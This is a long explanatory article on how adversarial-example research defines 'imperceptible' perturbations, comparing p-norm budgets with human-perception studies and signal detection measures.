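# Why "imperceptible" is hard to define for adversarial perturbations

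## What "imperceptible" does in the definition of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "truck". Researchers call the alteration the perturbation. They usually keep it small and describe it as imperceptible to people.

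The word "imperceptible" has no agreed formal meaning. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) noted that researchers still debated the exact properties of an adversarial example, particularly imperceptibility. The difficulty goes back to the first papers on adversarial examples.

### The first examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that the image network AlexNet labelled correctly. They then searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network f return a label l of their choosing. Formally, they minimised the length of r subject to f(x + r) = l, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their best-known figure "ostrich". The average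 distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If this is the root-mean-square change per pixel, the measure they define for their other experiments, it is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Szegedy et al. expected networks to withstand such changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". But their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show that the size of a change alone does not determine how much it reduces a classifier's accuracy. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the attacked classifiers to zero.

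A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs much less computation. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering its value increases the network's error, and then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the error. This produced the standard illustration of the field, a photograph of a panda that the network labels a gibbon, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints with the word "unnoticeable" in the caption. In that picture ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

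Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny steps are enough. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has n inputs, the average size of its weights is m, and the attacker shifts each input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The total then increases by ε·m·n. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the effect on the output, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

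Later networks still have this weakness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) reports on a conventionally trained network that labelled 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% when an attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

### The standard definition

Salvatore and colleagues state the definition in the form that most researchers now use. Take an image x whose correct label is known. A perturbation δ makes x + δ an adversarial example if two conditions hold:

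- the model's answer on x + δ differs from the correct label of x;
- ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, meaning that the p-norm of δ is no larger than the budget ε.

A p-norm is a formula for the size of a list of numbers. For p of 1 or more, one raises the absolute value of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. The 0-norm simply counts the values that changed, and the infinity-norm takes the largest single change. Suppose an attacker alters three pixel values by +8, −8 and +8. The 0-norm is 3. The 2-norm is √(64 + 64 + 64) = √192, or about 13.9, and the infinity-norm is 8. A second attacker who puts a change of +24 into one value and leaves the other two alone gets quite different readings:

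| Norm | +8, −8, +8 | +24, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | 3 | 1 |
| 1-norm | 24 | 24 |
| 2-norm | 13.9 | 24 |
| infinity-norm | 8 | 24 |

The second perturbation is smaller than the first in the 0-norm, equal in the 1-norm, and larger in the 2-norm and the infinity-norm. None of these norms depends on the signs or positions of the changes. For example, changes of +8, +8 and +8, which brighten a patch evenly, have the same norms as changes of +8, −8 and +8, which speckle it.

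Neither condition involves a human observer. Papers make the claim that people can't perceive the perturbation in the text around the formula, and some make it more strongly than others. Salvatore and colleagues write that the bound "often" makes the perturbation imperceptible. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, write that attackers confine perturbations to a range to ensure that they are imperceptible.

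The size of ε also varies. The panda example used one step of an 8-bit image. Guo and colleagues illustrate imperceptibility with a robin altered by at most 4/255. Salvatore and colleagues use 8/255, the common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels square. At that size, the attacker can change each of a picture's 3,072 values by up to eight steps. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and chose 16/255 by majority vote as the imperceptible level for one infinity-norm attack. These values span a factor of sixteen, but they need not contradict each other, because the kinds of image and viewing conditions differ. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that changes at 8/255 were perceptible on close inspection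 for a minority of its images, and it does not claim they were invisible.

### Three jobs for one number

Why have a budget at all? Researchers give at least three reasons, often without separating them.

One role of "imperceptible" is to justify giving x + δ the same label as x. A network's answer is wrong only if the correct label of x still holds for x + δ. If the perturbation had turned a cat into a dog, a network that answered "dog" would be right. In a standard test, the evaluator copies the label of x to everything within ε of it instead of relabeling the altered images by hand. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation.

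The budget also stands in for the claim that a person would not notice the change. In the usual scenario, someone screens inputs before they reach the classifier and rejects any that look suspicious. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used p-norms. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that p-norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Sen and colleagues then tested how well p-norms match human perception and found that the match was poor.

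The remaining reason is convenience. A p-norm is a short formula that an attack program can optimise against, and a fixed ε lets researchers compare defences by one figure, robust accuracy: the share of test images for which no perturbation of size ε or less causes an error. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, report that the p-norm version in the 2014 paper was intended as a toy problem where evaluation would be easy. Evaluation has turned out to be only moderately easy, because nobody can check every allowed perturbation. Testers instead run a set of strong attacks and count the failures, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy that a better attack may lower. According to Gilmer and colleagues, a handful of follow-up studies had shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

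These reasons call for different evidence. Showing that p-norms match human vision poorly weakens the claim that people won't notice small perturbations, but not the case for a convenient test problem. That case depends on whether progress on the test problem carries over to other attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues thought in 2018 that it did not.

The reasons also call for different values of ε. For the infinity-norm, Goodfellow and colleagues argued from recording precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes that small, at least where the classes are well separated. This argument doesn't cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight times larger. For MNIST they used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the whole brightness range, and a simple classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong. They defended this budget on the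 grounds that each MNIST pixel is roughly either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. But a change of about 64 steps out of 255 is hard to miss, so this budget preserves the label but does little to ensure that the change goes unnoticed.

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network trained to imitate people who look for faint objects in CT scans of a plastic test body. Besides bounding the norm of the perturbation δ, they explicitly required that h(x) = h(x + δ), where h is a human observer's report, consisting of a confidence score from 0 to 3 that an object is present and the object's position. They describe this equation as the condition that the perturbation stays imperceptible, but it is a weaker condition, because an observer could see new grain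 all over the scan and still report the same score and position.

### Four readings of the word

Balli and colleagues are in large company, because "imperceptible" covers several claims that differ in what the viewer gets to see and what the viewer has to judge:

- **Indistinguishable from the original.** The viewer has both images and cannot tell them apart.
- **Not recognised as altered.** The viewer has only x + δ and does not pick it out as tampered with.
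- **Given the same label.** The viewer may see the alteration plainly, but still calls the panda a panda.
- **Natural-looking.** The image passes for an ordinary input of its kind, whatever its history.

Gilmer and colleagues draw similar lines between the constraints an attacker might face. One might expect indistinguishability, as the strictest reading, to bring the others with it, and it very nearly does. But consider an unaltered photograph, which is trivially indistinguishable from itself. For *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), groups of participants saw 50 images without their originals, half of them altered, and marked each one "perturbed" or "clean". With a budget of 16 they flagged 42% of the altered images, and with a budget of 8 they flagged 27.4%. Their accuracy on the clean images fell too, so they were calling some untouched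 pictures perturbed. An image of that sort differs from its original by nothing at all and still fails when seen alone. (The false alarms also make the 42% hard to interpret. A participant who marked everything "clean" would flag 0% and would have shown nothing about visibility.)

Conversely, if an attacker recolours a parked car from red to blue, a viewer with both pictures spots the change at once, but a viewer who has never seen the original has no reason to suspect one. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that comparing a disguised face with the undisguised one matters only if a guard saw the undisguised face beforehand.

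An image can keep its label even when it has obviously been tampered with. One attack on MNIST changed the background of each image freely but left alone every pixel on or near the digit's strokes. The digits were still clear, but the best defence at the time, built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in the infinity-norm, classified none of them correctly. Similarly, viewers of a pirated boxing match tolerate a visibly cropped picture when the uploader has cropped it to get past a copyright filter.

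An image can look natural without keeping its original label. For example, a good prosthetic mask looks like a real face, but a guard would identify the wearer as someone else. Changes that preserve the label can also make an image look unnatural. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) criticises earlier attacks that shift an image's colours for producing unrealistic pictures that people easily notice.

Outside images, looking natural may be the only remaining meaning of "imperceptible". Ballet and colleagues consider a loan applicant who falsifies a form, and they define "imperceptible" as staying credible to an expert. Their attack therefore changes details an expert would hardly check, such as the number of pets, more readily than the applicant's income. On four financial datasets, its perturbations had on average 1.7 times the 2-norm of those from a standard attack, but scored as less perceptible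 when each field was weighted by its importance. The weights came from statistical correlations, and no expert looked at the forms, so the experiment shows how such a definition would work but not whether it is right.

### Two thresholds

Two distances make these readings measurable. The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that an observer reports noticing under stated viewing conditions. The label-change distance is the smallest change that would make a person label the image differently.

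Suppose someone adds a fixed pattern of noise to a panda photograph, one brightness step at a time. In this made-up example, a viewer first sees the noise at 6 steps and stops calling the picture a panda at 90. For this viewer and pattern, the noise is invisible at 4 steps. At 8 it is visible but doesn't change the label, and at 100 it is doubtful that "panda" is still the correct label. A different pattern would have different thresholds.

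Neither threshold is sharp. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, sketches accuracy declining gradually for both people and models as a perturbation grows, so any single reported threshold is a chosen point on such a curve. Borji also takes the true label from experts or physical measurement, and explicitly not from the average person, so the distance at which the label changes depends on the source of the label.

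Sen and colleagues turn the assumption behind the standard definition into a hypothesis that an experiment can refute. They imagine an ideal observer with the median perception of the population, and suppose that a single p works for all images. Each image x has its own threshold r(x), and the observer notices a change only if its p-norm is at least r(x). For a given image, the same threshold must apply to every kind of change, whether it is in the background or across an animal's eyes. Two changes to the same image that are both just noticeable must therefore have the same norm.

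Gilmer and colleagues drop the requirement and count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake as an adversarial example. Anyone who keeps it has to establish whether any formula, not just a p-norm, can determine from an image and an altered copy whether people would perceive the change.

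## Pixel distance and what people notice

If a distance formula matches human perception, all images with a just-noticeable change are equally far from the original. This requirement applies to norms and to any other distance formula.

In 2020 Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, turned this idea into a number. They write x₀ for the original photograph and v for a direction of change, such as "raise the red value of every pixel in this rectangle by 1". Taking a steps in that direction gives the image x₀ + av. Let a_v be the number of steps at which an average observer first notices the change. The condition number κ of a distance d is the largest of these just noticeable distances divided by the smallest:

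κ(d) = maxᵥ d(x₀ + a_v·v, x₀) / minᵥ d(x₀ + a_v·v, x₀)

A perfect measure would have κ = 1. If κ is 10, one just noticeable change is ten times as far from the original as another. Measuring κ doesn't require choosing a budget first, because κ compares the thresholds only with each other. An experiment can test only a few directions and will probably miss the extremes, so Sen and colleagues treat a measured κ as an underestimate.

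### Three photographs and ten directions

The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each resized to 299 × 299 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 268,203 values per picture. In eight of the ten directions, each step raised the chosen values by 1 if they had started below 128 and lowered them by 1 otherwise, so that up to 128 steps never ran off the scale. These directions changed:

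- the red value of a single pixel, either the central one or a random one;
- 288 values, which were the red values of 288 random pixels, the red values of 288 pixels around the animal's eyes, all three colours of 96 random pixels, or all three colours in a central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels;
- 30,603 values, in a central square of 101 × 101 pixels;
- all 268,203 values.

The remaining two directions followed noise from attacks on the image classifier Inception V3, one using the fast gradient sign method and the other using projected gradient descent, which repeats smaller steps of the same kind.

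Participants worked on their own computers or tablets. They saw the original, added or removed steps with the arrow keys, and submitted the picture when it first looked different. They could go back to the original at any time, and could give up if they saw no difference after 128 steps. Four extra trials checked their attention with an unrelated photograph that suddenly became very noisy at step 20. To pass, participants had to submit between steps 18 and 22 in all four trials. Of the 68 people enrolled, 42 passed, and the other 26 were excluded.

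The 2019 preprint by Sen and colleagues gives the simplest argument against p-norms. If a change shifts s values by a each, its p-norm is a·s^(1/p). If p-norms predicted what people notice, two changes to the same number of values would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Results for two images contradict this. On the cat image, the median participant noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37 steps, but needed 62 when the 288 values were scattered at random. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 100,000 experiments. On the panda image, the median was 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values and 31 for all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values.

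All p-norms also imply that people should notice a change sooner if it covers more of the picture. Participants mostly did, but on the panda picture the median participant noticed a change to the central square at 6 steps and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

When two changes cover different areas, the choice of p determines how much area counts relative to how much each pixel changes. On the cat, the median threshold was 35 steps for the small rectangle and 12 for the large square. The rectangle is therefore nearly three times as large a change as the square under the infinity-norm, but the square is larger under the 2-norm, by 2,099 to 594. They are equal at p ≈ 4.4. On the panda, the 96 scattered pixels match the central square at p ≈ 2.8 and the whole picture at p ≈ 5.8. A middle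 exponent is a compromise between such pairs, which is probably why the 3-norm fitted best when Sen and colleagues compared how widely each measure varied over all the just noticeable images.

### How large κ is

Besides p-norms, the experiment tested three alternatives. Earth mover's distance treats each picture as a collection of brightness values and measures the least total shift that turns one collection into the other, so a picture and a copy with its pixels shuffled have a distance of zero. SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares average brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two pictures. It equals 1 for identical pictures, so the experiment used 1 − SSIM as the distance. The third alternative was the distance between the two pictures' sets of 2,048 numbers, which Inception V3 computes just before it assigns a label.

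Sen and colleagues report these values of κ, based on the median of those participants who saw a change:

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| 2-norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| infinity-norm | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| network features (2-norm) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

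(The paper prints 499,559 for the macaw's 1-norm. This looks like a misprint, since the other values for the macaw imply 49,559.)

All of these ratios are far from 1, but the largest ones depend heavily on the one-pixel directions. For those directions, 50.8% and 51.6% of the answers were that no change was visible even at the maximum, and the table leaves these answers out. For the panda, the table implies that the people who did report a change to a single pixel typically did so at 34.5 steps. They noticed the whole-picture change at 9.5 steps, which has a 2-norm of 9.5 × √268,203, or about 4,920. Dividing that by 34.5 gives the 142.6 in the table. Counting "no change" as a threshold above 128 instead puts the typical one-pixel threshold at around 129 or higher and lowers the ratio to about 38 or less.

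What happens without the one-pixel directions? The preprint gives medians for enough of the other directions to set a lower limit for the panda:

| Norm | κ as reported | κ without single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 73,853 | at least 285 |
| 2-norm | 142.6 | at least 9.4 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | at least 3.3 |
| infinity-norm | 14 | about 14 |

The striking figures for the 1-norm and 2-norm come mainly from changes that half the participants never saw. The infinity-norm, which researchers use most, hardly improves. Its κ compares 288 scattered red values, noticed at about 57 steps, with attack noise, noticed at 4 steps.

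Sen and colleagues also calculated κ a second way. They counted "no change" as an infinitely high threshold and used the first quartile, the point by which a quarter of the participants had noticed. This keeps all the answers but describes unusually sensitive people. The 2-norm's κ under this method was 163 for the panda, 45.9 for the macaw and 61.4 for the cat. The exact figures therefore depend heavily on the method, although none is near 1.

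The alternatives did no better. The network's features are a particularly poor guide to when people notice attack noise, unsurprisingly, since an attack is designed to move those features. When people first noticed a change to the macaw, the features had moved by 13.6 with a projected gradient descent attack but by only 1.8 with scattered red pixels.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A mismatch between pixel distance and perception can cause two kinds of error. Sen and colleagues found an example of each with the usual infinity-norm budget of 8.

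When only the small central rectangle of the cat photograph was changed, Inception V3 labelled the picture "lynx" from 20 steps on, while the median participant noticed nothing until 35. Every picture in between is a successful attack that a typical person would not notice. A defender who considers only changes of up to 8 steps will not test for these attacks.

The median participant noticed the fast gradient sign method's noise on the panda at level 4, half of what the budget allows. A defender who trains a network to withstand this noise at levels from 4 to 8 is preparing for attacks that a human inspector would probably catch.

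Choosing another ε does not solve the problem. A budget of 34 would allow the unnoticed rectangles on the cat, but it would also allow the large central square, which people noticed starting at 12.

### Equal norms, different appearance

Because p-norms ignore signs, changes with identical norms can look quite different even when they cover a whole photograph. Take a colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels with no values close to 0 or 255. One copy has every value raised by 8. In another, a coin toss decides for each value whether it goes up or down by 8. Both perturbations have:

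- a 0-norm of 268,203;
- a 1-norm of 8 × 268,203 = 2,145,624;
- a 2-norm of 8 × √268,203 ≈ 4,143;
- a 3-norm of 8 × ∛268,203 ≈ 516;
- an infinity-norm of 8.

They are equal for every other p as well. The first copy is slightly brighter than the original, and a viewer who hadn't seen the original would hardly suspect a change. The second copy is covered in coloured grain.

The panda experiment comes close to this comparison. At the point where people noticed it, the attack noise had changed nearly every value by 4, some up and some down. The whole-picture direction also changed every value equally, but it pushed dark areas up and light areas down, which lowers the contrast without adding grain. People noticed it only at 9.5. (It was not a uniform shift, so the experiment doesn't give a threshold for the brighter copy.)

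Attacks with the same budget also differ in visibility. In a second user study for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, 10 participants looked at 40 images, 10 from each of four attacks, all with an infinity-norm budget of 16, and had to pick the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. The experimenters had told them that half the images were perturbed, although all of them were. The percentages therefore rank the attacks by visibility, but they don't show how many images people would have flagged if they could pick any number.

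Some recent papers are careful about what a budget implies. *RAID* (2025), which presents a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, notes that an infinity-norm bound alone does not quantify how much its perturbations distort an image, so it does not call them imperceptible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that perturbations with nearly equal 1-norms can differ on learned similarity measures, but adds that this does not directly show how well people would detect them.

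### Why the eye disagrees with the norm

People see some patterns better than others, which partly explains the difference. Vision scientists describe a pattern by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the visual field. People can make out stripes of a few cycles per degree at very low contrast, but they need more contrast for much broader or much finer stripes. On a monitor that shows 40 pixels per degree, stripes one pixel wide have 20 cycles per degree, and stripes five pixels wide have 4. If both patterns alternate between +8 and −8, their norms are the same, yet the broader stripes are far easier to see. Random noise contains every frequency the screen can show, so some of it always falls where the eye is most sensitive, while a uniform shift contains no stripes.

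Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on the picture, because a busy background can hide a faint pattern, an effect called masking. Engineers who embed invisible watermarks in pictures have to allow for this. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a formula that estimates the smallest visible difference at each pixel from the brightness of the surroundings and the strength of the local gradient, which is how steeply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The stronger the gradient, the larger the change that goes unseen. The formula also allows larger changes in blue than in red or green, because the eye is less sensitive to shifts in blue. A single ε for the whole picture does not account for these differences, so it permits as much noise in a clear sky as in a gravel path.

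Masking works best when the background contains frequencies similar to those of the added pattern. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* (2022) analysed THINGS, a database of more than 26,000 object photographs, and found that contrast decreases towards finer frequencies, as it does in natural images generally. This suggests that a typical photograph has relatively little fine detail to hide a fine-grained added pattern, except in its textured areas.

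Thresholds also differ between kinds of texture. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that people are most sensitive to the texture properties that vary most in nature. Correlations between pairs of pixels vary much more across natural image patches than correlations among three or four pixels, so people should notice changes in pairwise correlations most easily. The paper predicted thresholds from natural images and used people's responses only to set one overall scale. A p-norm does not measure any of these correlations, because it treats each pixel's change separately.

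*Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* (2023) points out that most early studies of detection in natural images tested only a few images, altered the images' statistics, or let observers compare the same image with and without the target. People can rarely make that comparison outside a laboratory. Participants in the panda experiment could also make it, and their thresholds might have been higher otherwise.

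Attention also plays a role. Borji objects that p-norms count all pixels alike, although those that form edges or salient regions matter more to people. People noticed changes to the cat's eyes at 37 steps, compared with 62 for pixels scattered over the whole picture. This may be because people tend to look at eyes and faces first, or because the eye pixels were next to each other and a cluster is easier to see wherever it is. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

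### Hiding a larger change

If texture masks noise, an attacker can make a perturbation less visible by moving it into busy regions, even if it has to be larger. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*. They modified the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign step until the network gives the attacker's label with the desired certainty. Their version first computes the entropy of the grey values around each pixel, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of neighbouring pixels with a given grey value. The entropy is 0 if all the pixels in a patch are the same grey, and it is higher when the patch has many different greys. The attack then alters only pixels whose entropy is above 4.2, which in bits corresponds to about 18 equally common grey values.

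An attack confined to fewer pixels usually needs more steps and changes each of those pixels more. In one example, Göpfert and colleagues reduced the overall strength of the allowed changes from 43% of a full attack to 14% and then 4%. The network still labelled the picture "slug" with over 99% certainty each time, but the attack took 14, 17 and then 86 steps.

The user study used 80 photographs altered with both methods. The 35 participants saw 240 pairs, each for five seconds, and said whether the two pictures were identical or different. They almost always recognised the pairs that really were identical. They judged most pairs from the standard attack to be different and most from the entropy-based attack to be identical. The difference between the methods was very large, about 2.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

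Participants called the entropy-based examples identical to the originals significantly less often than they did pairs that truly were identical, so the statistics do not quite support Göpfert and colleagues' conclusion that people do not perceive a difference. The attack was hard to see, but it left some artefacts around strong edges. Both attacks ran until the network was 99% certain, so the study did not hold the norm constant. It shows that placement can matter more than size, but it does not measure the effect of placement at equal size.

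*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce, 2019) sets a separate limit on the change to each pixel. The attack avoids areas of uniform colour and pixels along horizontal and vertical edges, where an altered pixel would stand out.

### When a small norm changes the label

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether people still give a perturbed image the same label, rather than whether they notice the change. They recruited 399 people online and asked them to sort small pictures into ten categories. Each person saw one of three sets: unaltered pictures, adversarial examples designed to fool only a network, or pictures with perturbations of about the same norm but designed to mislead people as well.

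For the 0-norm, the pictures were handwritten digits from MNIST. A standard attack produced the second set by changing 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the third set, a member of the team redrew the digits in a photo editor and changed only 4.5%, which is enough to add or erase a stroke. For the other norms, the pictures came from CIFAR-10. For the 2-norm, the attack began from a version with a high SSIM to the original for the second set and a low SSIM for the third, at the same distance from it. For the infinity-norm, the attack raised or lowered the SSIM after each step instead. The share of labels that agreed with the original ones was:

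| Limit on the perturbation | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| infinity-norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the redrawn digits were about as confident as the others. They were correctly naming the digit they saw, since someone had turned one digit into another. Giving every image within the limit its original label would count these correct answers as errors. With the photographs, people's confidence fell along with their accuracy, so many may have been unable to tell what the picture showed.

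The limits for the photographs were large, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, an infinity-norm of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, roughly three times the now common 8/255. A perturbation within 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture has a 2-norm of at most 1.74, far below 6. The study is good evidence that perturbations with equal norms can affect labels differently, but it does not show that people mislabel such photographs at 8/255.

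Sharif and colleagues also show that two images can look alike when the distance between them is large. After a slight shift and rotation, CIFAR-10 pictures of a dog and a horse each look much the same as before, but a network labels them "cat" and "truck". At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture have changed, and the 2-norm of the change is at least 15.83, more than twice the limit at which other perturbations made 43% of people's labels wrong. A small norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

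SSIM scores can also fail to match what people notice. The rotated horse scores only 0.36 against the original, while a portrait scores higher against a copy with another actor's face in it (0.95) than against a copy with added noise (0.87).

### Is a small enough budget safe?

One can reply that these failures only show that the budgets were too large. If ε is small enough, nobody will notice any change within it, even if it also excludes many larger changes that people would miss.

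For the panda, a lower limit seems at first to work. The lowest of the ten median thresholds in the infinity-norm was 4, so with a budget of 3 the typical participant would have missed every change tested. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, likewise found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations and detected larger ones only some of the time. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might guarantee similarity, but warn that an attack may then fail to find any adversarial examples. This is seldom an obstacle for undefended networks, since the original panda example needed only one brightness step.

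The common budgets are not that small. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 20 attacks on six sets of images and collected over 1,500 questionnaire responses. Most of the attacks made changes people could see. Ten were backdoor attacks, some of which add a visible patch, so the overall result is weak evidence about noise alone. But the default budget for the other ten was 8, twice the panda's threshold.

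There is also no value of ε that guarantees an invisible change in every picture. Ten directions cannot include every pattern, and a more visible pattern might have a threshold below 4. In smooth gradients, such as an evening sky, people sometimes see bands that differ from their neighbours by a single brightness step.

A more serious problem is that a small budget leaves out many changes people don't notice. For the panda picture, ε = 3 excludes changes of 4 to 9 steps across the whole image and changes of 4 to 30 steps to 96 scattered pixels, all of which the typical participant missed. It also excludes almost every slight rotation. Borji makes the general point that the imperceptible changes within ε are a small fraction of all the changes a network should withstand. A network can classify every image within the budget correctly and still mistake the cat for a lynx just outside it. So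 a small budget can support the claim that a particular change is invisible, but it can't establish that no invisible change will cause an error, which is what a defender needs to know.

Sharif and colleagues considered adjusting the definition by giving each picture its own threshold. The later experiment on the cat shows that this is not enough, because changes around the eyes and changes to scattered pixels had different thresholds in the same picture. Sharif and colleagues also considered combining several measures. They noted that requiring a change to be small on both of two measures excludes everything that either wrongly excludes, while requiring it to be small on only one admits everything that either wrongly admits.

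Even the panda's threshold of 4 is only a median. About half of the 42 participants had noticed the noise by that level, and some of them would have seen it at a lower one.

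## Who is looking, and under what conditions

The threshold for the panda image came from people who sat at their own screens, could switch back to the original with a keystroke, and knew that something would change. A just noticeable difference (JND) depends on the picture, the observer and the task, so other viewers in another setting would have produced a different threshold.

### What moves the threshold

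A perturbation is much easier to notice when the viewer also has the original. If the viewer can switch between the two versions in the same place, as in the panda experiment, the change appears as a flicker. The same change is harder to find when the pictures are side by side, because the eye has to move between them. A viewer who has only the altered picture must judge whether it looks odd on its own.

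Viewing times vary too. Göpfert and colleagues showed each pair for five seconds. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) showed each picture for two seconds, then gave participants ten seconds to score its artefacts from 1 to 5. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) let participants set their own pace in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing whether altered images pass as real, and average times were about six to eight seconds per picture. Their faster participants tended to do better, so looking longer may reflect doubt rather than improve accuracy.

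The screen matters because the eye responds to the size of a pattern in the visual field, not in pixels. One-pixel stripes that have 20 cycles per degree at the usual viewing distance have 10 at half that distance. If the viewer also doubles the size of the picture, the stripes have 5 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. Neither change affects the p-norm of the perturbation. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, add noise to photographs so that image generators cannot learn to imitate the people in them. They report that noise above 8/255 starts to show when the viewer zooms in.

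A laboratory can fix these conditions. The face-swapping study used one room and one 27-inch monitor. Fazlija and colleagues recruited online, so they could only ask participants to use a desktop or laptop computer, set the brightness to 100%, switch off blue-light filters and take off tinted glasses.

The study also tested participants' colour vision, because many of the attacks change an image's colours. In the first experiment, 17 of 128 people failed this test, although all 128 had reported normal colour vision. Some of the 17 may have been careless, since many people never chose the answer "I don't see a digit".

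Another check required participants to find the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. This makes sure that people understand the task, but it also removes some who are bad at spotting alterations. In one experiment, the average ratings hardly changed when Fazlija and colleagues included seven people who had got only four pairs right. Still, the people who pass such checks are probably more attentive than the public.

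People notice more alterations when they know to look for them. The study's advertisement asked people how good they were at detecting modified images, its instructions showed examples of alterations, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Someone scrolling past the same picture on a phone has no such prompting.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say "altered"

If one person flags 80% of altered pictures and another flags 40%, the first may have better eyes, or may just be quicker to call a picture altered. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two effects.

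The theory assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of oddness. Clean pictures vary in how odd they look, and so do altered ones, but the altered ones look odder on average. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If H is the share of altered pictures that the viewer flags and F is the share of clean pictures flagged by mistake, then

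d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into the matching position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. (This version assumes that both kinds of picture vary equally.) A viewer who cannot tell them apart flags both equally often and has a d′ of 0, wherever the cut-off lies.

The clean pictures are therefore as important as the altered ones. For *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw single pictures and judged each to be original or modified. The set contained 50 clean pictures and 50 from each of four attacks. The d′ values below follow from the reported shares:

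| Pictures | Judged original | Judged modified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | 8.5% | |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 43.0% | 1.20 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 80.8% | 2.24 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 81.0% | 2.25 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 88.5% | 2.57 |

People who could not tell DiffAttack's pictures from clean ones would have judged 91.5% of them to be original. The paper instead gives 50% as the chance level, which makes DiffAttack look as if it had beaten chance. A d′ of 1.20 means that someone shown one clean and one altered picture would pick out the altered one about 80% of the time. These figures are rough because the study had only eight participants, and the paper itself calls the study a directional signal.

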